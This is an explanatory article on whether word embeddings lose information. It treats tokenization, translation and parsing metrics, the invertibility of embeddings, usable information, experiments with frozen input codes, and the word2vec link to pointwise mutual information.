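# Information loss in word embeddings and its effect on language tasks

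## What is a word embedding, and what could it lose?

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word in a language-processing system. Neural networks add and multiply numbers, so a program that uses one for translation, parsing or conversation must first turn each input word into numbers. The list, or vector, usually holds a few hundred to a few thousand numbers, whose values are learned by training on text. It is much shorter than the simplest numerical code for words, which reserves a separate position for every word in the vocabulary. The shorter list may lose some differences between words, which could make translation or parsing worse.

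### From a sentence to rows of a table

A language system begins by cutting text into tokens, the units it reads and writes. A token can be a whole word, a piece of a word, a single character or a byte. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in *Speech and Language Processing* that most English tokens are words because English makes up so much of the training text. Words in other languages break into smaller pieces. The German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words but 27 tokens, including three for *Trägheit* (inertia). The University of Washington's *Tokenization* (2026) describes byte-pair encoding, a common way of finding the pieces. The method starts with single characters, merges the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a body of text, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

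Each token in the finished vocabulary has a number, its index, and the index picks out one row of a large matrix, the embedding table. Take a vocabulary of four words and embeddings of two numbers each, with made-up values:

| Index | Token | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | (0.1, 0.0) |
| 2 | cat | (0.9, 0.4) |
| 3 | dog | (0.8, 0.5) |
| 4 | sleeps | (−0.3, 0.7) |

Textbooks often describe the same step as a multiplication. The one-hot vector of a token is as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in that token's position and 0 everywhere else, so *dog* is (0, 0, 1, 0). Multiplying this vector by the table means taking 0 times the first row, 0 times the second, 1 times the third and 0 times the fourth, and adding them up:

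0·(0.1, 0.0) + 0·(0.9, 0.4) + 1·(0.8, 0.5) + 0·(−0.3, 0.7) = (0.8, 0.5)

That is the row for *dog*. Cho (2015), in *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation*, writes the multiplication as **E**ᵀ**w**ᵢ = **e**ᵢ, where **E** is the table, **w**ᵢ the one-hot vector of the i-th word and **e**ᵢ the i-th row. Programmers usually skip the multiplication and look the row up, which takes far less computation. Real tables are big. Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024, has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary and 16,384 numbers in each vector, so its table holds some 2.1 billion numbers. A one-hot vector for one of its tokens would be about eight times as long as the embedding.

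### Why dense vectors took over

Any two different one-hot vectors are at right angles to each other and exactly √2 apart, so *cat* is as far from *dog* as it is from *Tuesday*. Cho initially treats this even spacing as a merit, because the code assumes nothing about which words resemble which. But one-hot vectors grow with the vocabulary, and Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) note in *From Word Vectors to Multimodal Embeddings* that these vectors cannot show that two words are related. A system therefore cannot apply what it learns about one word to another.

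Dense vectors let a model apply what it learns about one word to related words. Cho illustrates this with a three-sentence corpus containing the phrases *three teams*, *four teams* and *four groups*. *Three groups* never occurs, so a model that only counts word pairs gives it a probability of zero unless it includes a correction for unseen pairs. A neural language model computes a vector from the context word and compares it with an output vector for each possible next word. Because *three* and *four* must both give *teams* a high probability, training pulls their context vectors together. It also pulls together the output vectors of *teams* and *groups*, since both must be likely after *four*. The context vector of *three* then also matches the output vector of *groups*, so the unseen phrase gets a reasonable probability.

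The same mechanism could also lose information. If training pushes *three* and *four* towards the same point, the model gains a generalisation but may lose a distinction that a translator badly needs. Cho's argument does not imply that this must happen. Leaving normalising constants aside, two contexts give *teams* the same probability whenever the difference between their vectors is at right angles to the output vector of *teams*, and the vectors can still differ in every other direction. So *three* and *four* can behave identically before *teams* and remain distinct elsewhere, provided the vectors have enough dimensions.

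### Meaning from context

Two words count as "related" here if they appear in similar contexts. The linguist Zellig Harris proposed in 1954 that words differ in meaning roughly as much as they differ in their surroundings, an idea known as the distributional hypothesis. Martin Joos had suggested something similar in 1950, and J. R. Firth popularised the idea later in the decade. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with *ongchoi*, a loanword from Cantonese. A reader who has seen the word only in sentences about garlic, rice and salty sauces can guess that it names a leafy green, because *spinach* and *chard* appear in similar sentences.

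A computer can apply the idea by counting how often other words occur within, say, four positions of each word. In counts from Wikipedia that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, *pie* occurs near *cherry* 442 times and near *digital* 5 times, while *computer* occurs near *cherry* twice and near *digital* 1,670 times. Each word's counts already work as a vector, but that vector is as long as the vocabulary (often 10,000 to 50,000 entries) and mostly zeros.

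Much of the later work was on getting shorter vectors. Latent semantic analysis, introduced in 1990, starts from a table of how often each word occurs in each document and keeps only the directions that account for most of the variation in it, typically a few hundred. In 2003, Yoshua Bengio and three colleagues instead used a neural language model. Their network looked up the embeddings of the preceding few words, joined them end to end, passed the result through a hidden layer and gave every word in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusted the embedding table along with the rest of the network, so the word vectors were a by-product of learning to predict the next word. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google published word2vec, which dropped the hidden layer and trained vectors by predicting either the neighbours from a word or the word from its neighbours.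 GloVe, developed at Stanford and published in 2014, fitted vectors directly to co-occurrence counts.

Word2vec and GloVe produce static embeddings, in which a word has the same vector wherever it occurs. *Mouse*, for example, gets one vector for both the rodent and the computer device. Contextual vectors, which became standard around 2018 with the models ELMo and BERT, are computed separately for each occurrence of a word from the sentence around it. A large language model still looks up one fixed row per token in an embedding table at its input, then builds contextual vectors from those rows in later layers. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Distributional Semantics* describes these input embeddings as "effectively the lexicon of the LLM". A distinction missing from the row for *mouse* may therefore be present in the vector that the model computes for *mouse* in a sentence about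 cheese.

### Three things that "loss" can mean

People who say that embeddings lose information may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one can be irrelevant to the others.

The simplest claim of information loss is that a vector no longer identifies its word. This happens when two words share a vector, which was common in older systems with vocabularies of whole words. Lecture slides from the University of Washington give the example of a fan of the Milky Way. If *Milky* is not in the vocabulary, the system replaces it with a general marker for unknown words. Every other missing word gets the same marker and therefore the same row of the embedding table, so no later layer can distinguish them from that row alone. At best, the rest of the sentence allows a good guess, as *Way* does here.

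Another claim is that an embedding loses distributional information, meaning what a corpus shows about the contexts in which a word occurs. A vector can identify its word perfectly and still omit facts about how people use it. Suppose a program reads *the dog chased the cat* and counts neighbours within four positions without recording their order. In the resulting table, the rows for *dog* and *cat* each gain one count for *chased* and two for *the*. The two rows don't show which animal did the chasing, because the counts don't record which word came before the verb. Over a large corpus, some of this information may be recoverable indirectly, since *dog* and *cat* also occur near different words.

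The third claim is about usable information, meaning what a given kind of model can extract from a vector, which may be less than the vector contains. A thought experiment from Cho illustrates the difference. Suppose a classifier must sort English words into positive and negative ones, and has only two labelled examples, *happy* and *sad*. With one-hot inputs, training adjusts only the weights that belong to those two words. The classifier can then only guess the label of *cheerful*, even though the vector identifies the word exactly and anyone with a dictionary could work out the answer. If the classifier instead uses embeddings trained beforehand on a large corpus, and gives each new word the label of the nearest example, it will label *cheerful* correctly as long as words of similar sentiment lie close together. Usability also depends on the classifier and its training data, since the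 one-hot version would work perfectly well if it had a label for every word in the vocabulary.

A one-hot vector preserves a word's identity completely, but it contains no distributional information and is nearly useless to a classifier trained on only two examples. A dense embedding could do the opposite, giving two rare words nearly identical vectors that still hold much easily read information about what kind of words they are. Whether embeddings "lose information", and whether the loss limits a language system, therefore depends on whether we mean identity, distributional information, or usefulness to a classifier.

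### Translation and its score

The practical effects of losing information only show up in a task. Translation is demanding for word vectors because the system has to choose particular words in another language, and a near neighbour of the right word may be a mistake. The output is also hard to score because one sentence has many acceptable translations.

The most widely used automatic score in this literature is BLEU, which compares a system's output with one or more human reference translations. It rests on n-grams, runs of n words in a row. For n from 1 to 4, one computes the precision *pₙ*, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. An n-gram earns credit at most as many times as the reference contains it, so an output consisting of *a a a a* gets credit for only two words if the reference has two *a*'s. The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions times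 a brevity penalty:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

BP is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference; otherwise it is exp(1 − r/l), for a reference of r words and an output of l words. The penalty prevents a very short output from getting a perfect score. In Cho's example, the reference is *I like a llama, a cute animal that lives in South America*, and the output is *cute animal that lives*. All four precisions equal 1, but the reference has 12 words and the output has 4, so the penalty is exp(−2) and the score falls to about 0.135. (Cho prints 0.064, which would fit a reference of 15 tokens.) Researchers usually compute the counts over a whole test set and multiply the score by 100.

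BLEU alone cannot show whether a system confuses words harmlessly or harmfully, which matters a good deal for questions about embeddings. Suppose an output matches Cho's reference except that it has *alpaca* in place of *llama*. The precisions are 11/12, 9/11, 7/10 and 5/9, and the score is about 0.73. An output with *sweet* in place of *cute* gets exactly the same score, although the first error changes the animal and the second hardly changes the meaning. BLEU is also unreliable for comparing very different systems. It agreed well with human judgements when its inventors introduced it, but Cho cites later work by Callison-Burch and colleagues in which it underrated systems that did not use the then-dominant phrase-based statistical method.

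### Parsing and its scores

Parsing is working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Much of it depends on broad properties of words, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, so it might tolerate vectors that have lost detail better than translation does. But some decisions depend on the particular words. In Groucho Marx's line *I shot an elephant in my pajamas*, grammar allows *in my pajamas* to go with either *shot* or *elephant*, and choosing the sensible reading requires knowing that people wear pajamas and elephants don't.

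Parsers produce one of two kinds of tree. A constituency tree groups words into nested phrases. For example, *an elephant in my pajamas* forms a single noun phrase only if the elephant is wearing the pajamas. A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on, its head, and labels the link, without grouping words into phrases. In *I prefer the morning flight through Denver*, the verb *prefer* is the root, *I* attaches to it as subject and *flight* as object, and *morning* and *Denver* both attach to *flight*.

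The usual score for constituency trees is bracket F1. A phrase in the parser's tree counts as correct if the reference tree has a phrase with the same start, end and label. Precision is the share of the parser's phrases that are correct, recall is the share of the reference phrases that the parser found, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). Lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin use *She saw it* as an example. The reference tree has four phrases: the whole sentence, *She*, *saw it* and *it*. A bad parser mistakes *saw* for a noun and, because of that one error, outputs three phrases: the whole sentence, *She saw* and *it*. Two of them match the reference, so precision is 2/3, recall is 2/4 and F1 is 0.57.

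Attachment scores measure the accuracy of dependency parsers. The unlabeled attachment score (UAS) is the percentage of words assigned the right head, and the labeled attachment score (LAS) also requires the right label on the link. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a parser given *Book me the flight through Houston* wrongly attaches *me* to *flight*, and correctly attaches *flight* to *Book* but with the wrong label. Five of the six words have the right head, so the UAS is 5/6, and four have both the right head and the right label, so the LAS is 2/3.

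Both attachment scores give each occurrence of a word equal weight, and common words make up most of any text. A parser could therefore mishandle thousands of rare words with very little effect on its average score. The same is true of bracket F1 and BLEU, so a small drop in any of these scores doesn't rule out a large loss of information about words that are rare in the test set.

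## Is the word itself lost when it becomes a vector?

The word is usually not lost. If every row of an embedding table is different, anyone who has the table can turn a vector back into its token by searching for the matching row. In the four-word table for *the*, *cat*, *dog* and *sleeps*, the vector (0.8, 0.5) matches only the row for *dog*. The lookup from token to vector is then an injective function, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs, so it has an inverse on its outputs.

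A search of the embedding table can recover a token from its vector as long as every row is different, even if the vectors are short. Even one number per token would be enough if the first token got 1, the second got 2, and so on. A single matrix multiplication is more limited. It could not turn all the rows of a table with 49,152 rows of 300 numbers back into one-hot vectors, because the table has rank at most 300.

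An embedding also has more than enough bits to identify its token. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 49,152 takes 16 bits, since 15 bits can distinguish only 32,768 tokens and 16 can distinguish 65,536. An embedding of 300 numbers at 32 bits each has 9,600 bits, which is 600 times as many as needed.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that training has probability zero of making two rows identical. The proof covers a harder case than the lookup, in which a transformer, the kind of network behind today's large language models, turns a whole prompt into one vector at its last token. For two different prompts, the squared distance between the final vectors is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the model's parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. Some parameter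 setting always separates the two prompts, which rules out the first possibility. Random starting values therefore have probability zero of producing a collision, and ordinary gradient descent keeps that probability at zero.

The proof assumes infinitely precise numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision. So Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the final vectors of 100,000 real prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in six models, and found no two identical. They then recovered prompts from the vectors by trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduced the vector there. On GPT-2 Small, this recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts exactly, in an average of 28 seconds each. The method needs the model itself and the vectors at every position. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that injectivity guarantees a single correct answer, but that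 answer may still be hard to compute.

### When identity does disappear

Some words become indistinguishable from others before they reach the embedding table. Many older systems converted text to lower case, which merges *Polish* with *polish*. Stripping accents merges the German *schön* (beautiful) with *schon* (already). The marker for unknown words merges all words outside the vocabulary, as in the example of *Milky*. Vocabularies of word pieces mostly avoid that marker, and byte-level language models avoid it completely, since 256 byte values can spell any text. According to Salesky's lecture slides, a system may handle emoji or odd spellings badly even when it has tokens for them. In that case the token is still distinct, but the system has learned little about it.

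Other systems deliberately let tokens share rows to save memory. A hash function, a fixed formula that turns a token's spelling into a row number, decides which tokens share. *Multi hash embeddings in spaCy* (2022), about a popular language-processing library, gives the probability that a word shares its row with at least one other as

1 − (1 − 1/n)^(V−1)

for n rows and V words. With 50,000 words and 5,000 rows this comes to 0.99995, so all but about two of the words share a row. (The paper prints 49,663 colliding words, which would fit a table of 10,000 rows.) The remedy is to use several hash functions, let each of them pick a row, and combine the rows. Two words then get the same vector only if all the picks agree. Four functions give 5,000⁴ possible combinations, and the same formula puts a word's chance of a collision at about 8 in 100 billion. The table has ten times fewer rows than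 there are words, yet almost certainly gives each word its own vector.

*Hash Embeddings for Efficient Word Representations* (2017) uses the same remedy, and argues that many collisions would do little harm anyway because only a few tokens matter for a typical task. That may not hold for a language model, which has to predict all kinds of text. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) reports that in models with extra hashed tables for runs of several tokens, collisions made learning less efficient and the models worse.

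Large enough noise or rounding errors can also make it impossible to recover a word from its vector. If the two closest rows of a table are a distance δ apart, a vector that moves by less than δ/2 is still nearer to its own row than to any other, so a search for the nearest row finds the right token. In the four-word table, *cat* (0.9, 0.4) and *dog* (0.8, 0.5) are 0.14 apart, so the search still finds the right word after any disturbance smaller than 0.07. But rounding every number to the nearest half turns both vectors into (1.0, 0.5), and the search can no longer distinguish *cat* from *dog*.

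Different prompts can end up with the same vector in real models, but only after severe rounding. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, Von Strauss (2025) rounded the vectors inside LLaMA-3 and Qwen models. He found no collisions between prompts at 8 bits per number and a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none when they rounded a model's weights to 4 bits. These results are compatible because rounding the weights changes how a model computes its vectors but doesn't round the vectors themselves.

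### What a vector can add

If an embedding keeps the word's identity, could it also contain something more? In one strict sense it can't. Information theory measures what a variable X reveals about a variable Y by their mutual information, I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X). Here H(Y) is the entropy of Y, the average uncertainty about it in bits, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. The data processing inequality states that no function f of X can reveal more about Y than X does:

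I(f(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

A token's embedding is looked up in a table, so it contains at most as much information as the token does about anything one might want to predict, such as the token's part of speech or its correct translation. If all rows of the table are distinct, the token can be recovered from the embedding, so the two contain the same amount of information.

Embeddings trained on a large corpus still often help a great deal. Mutual information describes what an ideal predictor could do if it already knew how words and labels go together, but a real classifier has to learn that from examples. An embedding table trained on other text gives it a head start. The knowledge from that text is stored in the table, and the input token only selects which row to use.

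Pretrained vectors can help a lot when examples are scarce. *Learning Emotion from 100 Observations* (2018) compared ways of training embeddings for networks that predict emotion from very little data. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.28 with the true ratings when the vectors were learned from scratch, and 0.63 when they were pretrained and kept frozen. Adjusting the pretrained vectors during training lowered the correlation to 0.58, perhaps because the networks had so many adjustable numbers that they overfit.

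The advantage can vanish with more data. *Where's the Learning in Representation Learning for Compositional Semantics* (2022) studied thematic fit, which is how well a word suits a role in an event (a knife suits cutting better than a spoon does). Frozen GloVe vectors did much better than frozen random ones. Once training could adjust the vectors, the random ones did as well as GloVe, and adjusting them on 1% of the training data closed nearly all the gap.

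### Present but not usable

Mutual information doesn't account for how hard it is to extract an answer. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power could decode it, so by this measure it carries as much information as the plain text, even though anyone who can't break the code learns almost nothing from it.

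Their definition takes this into account by fixing in advance a family 𝒱 of models that the reader may use. Write f[x](y) for the probability that a model f gives to the answer y after seeing x. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that any model in the family can achieve:

H𝒱(Y | X) = min over f in 𝒱 of the average of −log₂ f[X](Y)

(Strictly it is an infimum, a value that the models may only approach.) The usable information, or 𝒱-information, is the improvement over having no input at all, written ∅:

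I𝒱(X → Y) = H𝒱(Y | ∅) − H𝒱(Y | X)

If 𝒱 contains every possible function, this equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family it can be much lower.

A toy vocabulary of two nouns and two verbs, all equally common, shows how far apart the two measures can be. Here are two ways of giving each word a two-bit code:

| Word | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| cat (noun) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| dog (noun) | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
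| eat (verb) | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| bring (verb) | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both codes identify every word, so both contain the full 1 bit of information about whether a word is a noun or a verb. Let 𝒱 be the simplest common classifiers, which multiply each bit by a weight, add a constant and convert the total into a probability. With Code B, a large weight on the first bit separates nouns from verbs almost perfectly, so the usable information is 1 bit. With Code A, no weights do better than giving every word a probability of one half, so the usable information is zero. A network with one hidden layer can check whether the two bits are equal, so for that family Code A is as good as Code B.

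Changing Code A into Code B is a form of processing, and it raises the usable information from 0 to 1 bit. Xu and colleagues describe such cases as violations of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) does not count them as violations, on the ground that a good feature only makes existing information more usable and creates none. The disagreement is only about wording, since the inequality is a theorem about mutual information and doesn't hold for usable information.

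Experiments with real word vectors show the same gap. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property of a word from its vector, to name parts of speech in eleven languages. They compared three kinds of word vector that ignore context: fastText embeddings, which come from a large separate corpus; a one-hot code followed by a trainable layer; and random vectors that never change. All three tell the probe which word it is looking at. These are the accuracies for four of the languages:

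| Language | Training words | fastText | One-hot | Fixed random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| English | 203,762 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Basque | 72,869 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

A probe with one-hot or random vectors can only guess when a word was not in its training data, as with *cheerful* in Cho's example. The advantage of fastText was largest in Tamil, which had by far the least training data of the four languages.

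Pimentel and colleagues also tested contextual vectors from BERT. In theory these contain at least as much information as any of the three tables, because each BERT vector determines which word it came from. Yet the BERT probe scored 0.92 in Basque, slightly below fastText. They attribute such reversals to the difficulty of learning the right function from limited data. A low probe score is therefore weak evidence that information is absent. They argue that researchers who want to find out what a vector contains should use the strongest probe available.

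### Language models with fixed codes

A large language model has dozens of layers above its embedding table, so it might be able to use codes that a simple classifier couldn't. In October 2026, Bochkov tested this in *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* by replacing the table with codes that only identify each token. The vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, and each token's code is its index number in 16 binary digits, lowest digit first. Token 5, for example, becomes 1, 0, 1 followed by thirteen zeros. The model repeats the 16 digits 128 times to fill the 2,048 numbers that its first layer takes as input. The codes stay fixed during training and were not designed to reflect meaning.

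Bochkov trained five models from scratch on educational web text, each with 1.7 to 1.8 billion parameters. Each made 100 billion next-token predictions in training. The first had an ordinary learned table, and the second had the plain binary codes. The third scrambled the codes with a fixed reversible formula, to test whether the numbering of the tokens mattered. The fourth used the plain codes but had 25 layers instead of 24, which restored about two-thirds of the parameters saved by dropping the table. The fifth normalised the codes to the size that learned rows have at the start of training, which shrinks a code with eight 1s from length 32 to 0.9.

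The table gives their accuracy in percent on three benchmarks. The task in HellaSwag is to choose the most sensible of four continuations of a passage. In PIQA, it is to choose the better of two ways to do something physical, and in LAMBADA, it is to predict the last word of a passage without being given options.

| Input | HellaSwag | PIQA | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned table | 57.79 | 72.69 | 47.72 |
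| Plain codes | 52.40 | 70.51 | 42.75 |
| Scrambled codes | 51.44 | 71.16 | 42.29 |
| Plain codes, extra layer | 52.85 | 70.46 | 42.85 |
| Normalised codes | 53.34 | 71.49 | 44.52 |

All four fixed-code models score far above guessing, which would give 25% on HellaSwag and 50% on PIQA, so a language model of this size can work without a learned input table. The table is clearly useful, though, because the learned-table model leads the best fixed-code model by 4.45 points on HellaSwag, 1.20 on PIQA and 3.20 on LAMBADA. Bochkov also tested the models after 48 billion predictions, and by then the learned-table model had already passed every fixed-code model's final HellaSwag and PIQA scores. On those two tests, using fixed codes instead of a learned table lowered scores more than halving the training would have.

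Some of the gap between the plain codes and the learned table came from the size of the codes. Normalising them raised the LAMBADA score by 1.77 points, about a third of the gap, and by almost the same amount (1.80) at the halfway point. Normalising adds no information about the words, so it must have helped by making the codes easier for the network to use. The extra layer barely changed the LAMBADA score, which suggests that the missing parameters explain little of the gap. Scrambling the codes lowered the HellaSwag and LAMBADA scores by at most a point, so the exact numbering doesn't seem to matter much.

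Each of the five models had only one training run, so nobody knows how much these scores would vary with a different random start. That is a bigger worry for the small differences among the fixed codes than for the HellaSwag gap, where the error from the choice of test questions is about half a point per model. Bochkov could learn little or nothing from three of the other benchmarks. On MMLU (exam questions) and CommonsenseQA, every model, including the one with a learned table, scored about as well as guessing, and on OpenBookQA the plain codes and the learned table scored almost the same.

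It is also unclear which property of the codes causes the loss. The codes are frozen, unlike a learned table, and they vary in only 16 independent directions, while a learned table can use all 2,048. Two controls would help separate these effects: a learned table with 16 numbers per token, and frozen random vectors in place of binary codes. Bochkov lists such comparisons as future work. All five models also kept a trainable output layer with a separate vector for every token, so they could still learn something about each word there.

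A smaller study, *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (Bochkov, 2026), gave a different ranking. Bochkov trained models of about half a billion parameters on 16 to 17 billion tokens, with three random starts for each kind of input. Average perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens that a model is choosing between, was 2.36 for plain codes, 2.39 for scrambled codes and 2.44 for the learned table. Lower is better, but the best and worst averages differ by only about 3%, less than the 4.5% to 4.8% difference between runs of the same kind of model. Bochkov therefore doesn't claim that the codes are better than the table or that they are equivalent to it. The learned table may have done better than the codes in the larger study because about six times as much training gave its rows more time to become useful. This is only a guess, because the two studies also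 used different vocabularies, model designs and data.

In an earlier paper, *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025), Bochkov drew each token in a standard font, shrank the image to a small square, compressed it into a vector and froze the result. The vectors reflect what a token looks like and mostly not what it means. Models of up to half a billion parameters learned about as fast with these vectors as with trainable ones. When Bochkov replaced the pictures with random black and white dots as a control, the model still learned, but 5 to 10 times more slowly. Random dots identify a token just as well as a picture does, so the model slowed down because the vectors were harder to use, not because they had lost the token's identity.

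Bochkov also reports that the frozen picture-based embeddings beat trainable ones on MMLU, by 22.29% to 11.37%, and suggests that trainable embeddings do worse because they have to learn both a token's form and its meaning. The comparison is weak evidence because both models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing on MMLU's four-option questions. A score as low as 11% suggests that the model often failed to give a valid answer.

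No other group appears to have replicated these experiments or published a criticism of them. The closest independent work addresses slightly different questions. *Full Glyph Images Beat Token Embeddings* (2026) found that images of characters worked better than token embeddings for Chinese, but that the advantage did not carry over directly to English. Translation researchers have dropped the embedding table entirely and fed one-hot bytes to the model. *Improving Low Compute Language Modeling with In-Domain Embedding Initialisation* (2020) tried random and pretrained input vectors, both frozen and trainable, in an older type of language model. Random starting vectors did considerably worse than pretrained ones once the text included rare words, for which a model has the fewest training examples.

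## What does word2vec keep of the text it was trained on?

An embedding table can keep every word distinct and still hold little of the information in the training text about how those words are used. Word2vec is well suited to measuring this loss of distributional information because its training method is simple. A few lines of algebra are enough to derive exactly what its vectors would contain if they had as many dimensions as necessary. Real vectors have a few hundred dimensions, and researchers have measured and partly explained how they fall short of that ideal.

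### How word2vec trains its vectors

The most widely used version of word2vec, skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS), first turns a text into a list of word pairs. A window moves through the text one word at a time and pairs the word in the middle with each neighbour up to a fixed distance away. In *she drank hot coffee before work*, a window of two words on each side pairs *hot* with *she*, *drank*, *coffee* and *before*. For each of these positive pairs, the program also makes k negative pairs, such as *hot* and *parliament*, by keeping the middle word and drawing the other at random from the corpus. Mikolov and colleagues, who published word2vec, recommend a k of about 5 for large corpora.

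Every word has two vectors: a word vector **w** for when it is in the middle of the window, and a context vector **c** for when it is a neighbour. The model estimates the probability that a pair is positive as σ(**w**·**c**), where **w**·**c** is the dot product (multiply the vectors number by number and add up the results) and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training tries to make this probability high for positive pairs and low for negative ones. For one positive pair, it maximises

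log σ(**w**·**c**) + k · average of log σ(−**w**·**c′**)

where **c′** is the context vector of a randomly drawn word. Each positive pair moves **w** a little towards **c**, and each negative pair moves it a little away from **c′**. Words with similar neighbours, such as *hot* and *cold*, therefore end up close together, like *three* and *four* in Cho's example. After training, users normally keep the word vectors and throw the context vectors away.

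### The ideal value of each product

In 2014, Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what this procedure is aiming at. Their derivation collects everything in the training objective that depends on one particular word w and one particular context word c. Write n(w, c) for the number of times the two form a positive pair, n(w) and n(c) for the number of positive pairs that contain each of them, and N for the total number of positive pairs. The pair (w, c) then turns up as a positive pair n(w, c) times. It also turns up as a negative pair, because w has n(w) positive pairs, each brings k random draws, and each draw gives c with probability n(c)/N. That makes k·n(w)·n(c)/N negative pairs on average. With x for the product **w**·**c**, the pair's share of the objective is

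n(w, c) · log σ(x) + k · n(w)·n(c)/N · log σ(−x)

If the vectors have enough dimensions, every product can take any value without disturbing the others, so each x can sit at its own maximum. There the slope is zero:

n(w, c) · σ(−x) = k · n(w)·n(c)/N · σ(x)

Since σ(x)/σ(−x) = eˣ, this gives

x = log [ n(w, c)·N / (n(w)·n(c)) ] − log k

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words, the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. So the ideal dot product of a word vector and a context vector is PMI(w, c) − log k.

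Suppose chance predicts that two words will form 2 pairs in a corpus, and they actually form 40. The ratio is 20, so the PMI is log 20, or about 3.00. With k = 5, the ideal product is 3.00 − 1.61 = 1.39, which corresponds to a probability of σ(1.39) = 0.8. This matches the share of positive examples in the training data, which contain 40 positive copies of the pair and about 5 × 2 = 10 negative ones.

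With enough dimensions, SGNS loses nothing about how often pairs of words occur together. Anyone with both sets of vectors and the frequency of each word could recover the original pair counts, except for pairs that never occur. The PMI of those pairs is the logarithm of zero, or minus infinity. No finite vectors can produce that, so the vectors for such pairs keep moving apart until training ends.

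GloVe, the other widely used static method, has a similar target. It fits the dot product of two words' vectors, plus an adjustable constant for each word, to the logarithm of the words' raw co-occurrence count.

### Losses on the way to the table of counts

The derivation starts from a list of word pairs, which already leaves out much of the text. Words outside the vocabulary are removed first. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) trained on Wikipedia with a vocabulary of the 10,000 most common words. This vocabulary covered 87% of the words in the text, but only 53% of the questions in a standard test of word analogies. They also replaced numerals and punctuation with spaces.

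SGNS also discards anything outside the window. Levy and Goldberg used two words on each side, so a verb and its subject never form a pair if three words separate them. Inside the window, SGNS ignores order, so its pairs don't show who chased whom in *the dog chased the cat*. The algebra would still work if "*chased*, one place to the right" and "*chased*, one place to the left" were separate contexts, but the table would then need more columns and each count would be smaller.

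Word2vec keeps the distance between two words only through its effect on how often the pair is counted. For each middle word, the original program picks a window size at random between 1 and the maximum L, so a neighbour d places away falls in the window with probability (L + 1 − d)/L. With L = 5, the program always uses the adjacent word and uses the fifth word one time in five. A pair therefore gets a higher count if its words usually stand next to each other than if they usually stand further apart. But the total doesn't show whether the pair occurred often at a distance or less often side by side.

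The table also doesn't record which neighbours occurred together. *Bank* has high counts with both *river* and *loan*, but its row doesn't show that these counts come from different sentences.

Two other features of the program deliberately change the counts. First, it randomly skips occurrences of very common words. A word that makes up 5% of the text, roughly the share of *the* in English, is kept about one time in six. In the analysis by Karkada and colleagues, this scales positive and negative pairs alike, so it cancels out of the ideal product and only reduces how much the common words matter in training. Second, the program draws random words in proportion to their count raised to the power 3/4, so it picks rare words more often than it would in proportion to their frequency. This changes the ideal product, but only by replacing the context word's frequency in the PMI formula with a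 flattened version.

### Rare pairs and discarded vectors

When the vectors have too few dimensions to reach every ideal product, training compromises most on rare pairs. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) states the weights, which Levy and Goldberg had left implicit. Each pair's weight is proportional to the number of its positive copies plus the expected number of its negative ones. In the example above, that is 40 + 10 = 50. A pair with 4 positive copies and 1 expected negative one has the same ideal product, 1.39, but a weight of only 5, so missing the target by the same amount raises the training loss a tenth as much.

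In *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018) sampled word pairs from Wikipedia and compared the dot product of their SGNS vectors with PMI − log k. The errors centred on zero and varied less for pairs that occurred more often. With the same vectors, accuracy was 95.4% on analogy questions about common countries and their capitals (*Paris* is to *France* as *Berlin* is to what?), but only 9.2% on questions about countries and their currencies. A typical country and its capital occurred together about 3,400 times, compared with 19 times for a typical country and its currency.

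Frequency can't be the whole explanation. Adjective-to-adverb questions had a median count of 46, and the vectors still got half of them right, while city-and-state questions had a median of 4,483 and scored 74.4%. For the rarest pairs, the corpus is poor evidence. One more sentence that mentions a country with its currency raises a count of 19 by 5%, so even a perfect copy of the table of counts would reflect a good deal of chance. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that large errors on rare pairs may even help by blurring patterns that the data don't support well.

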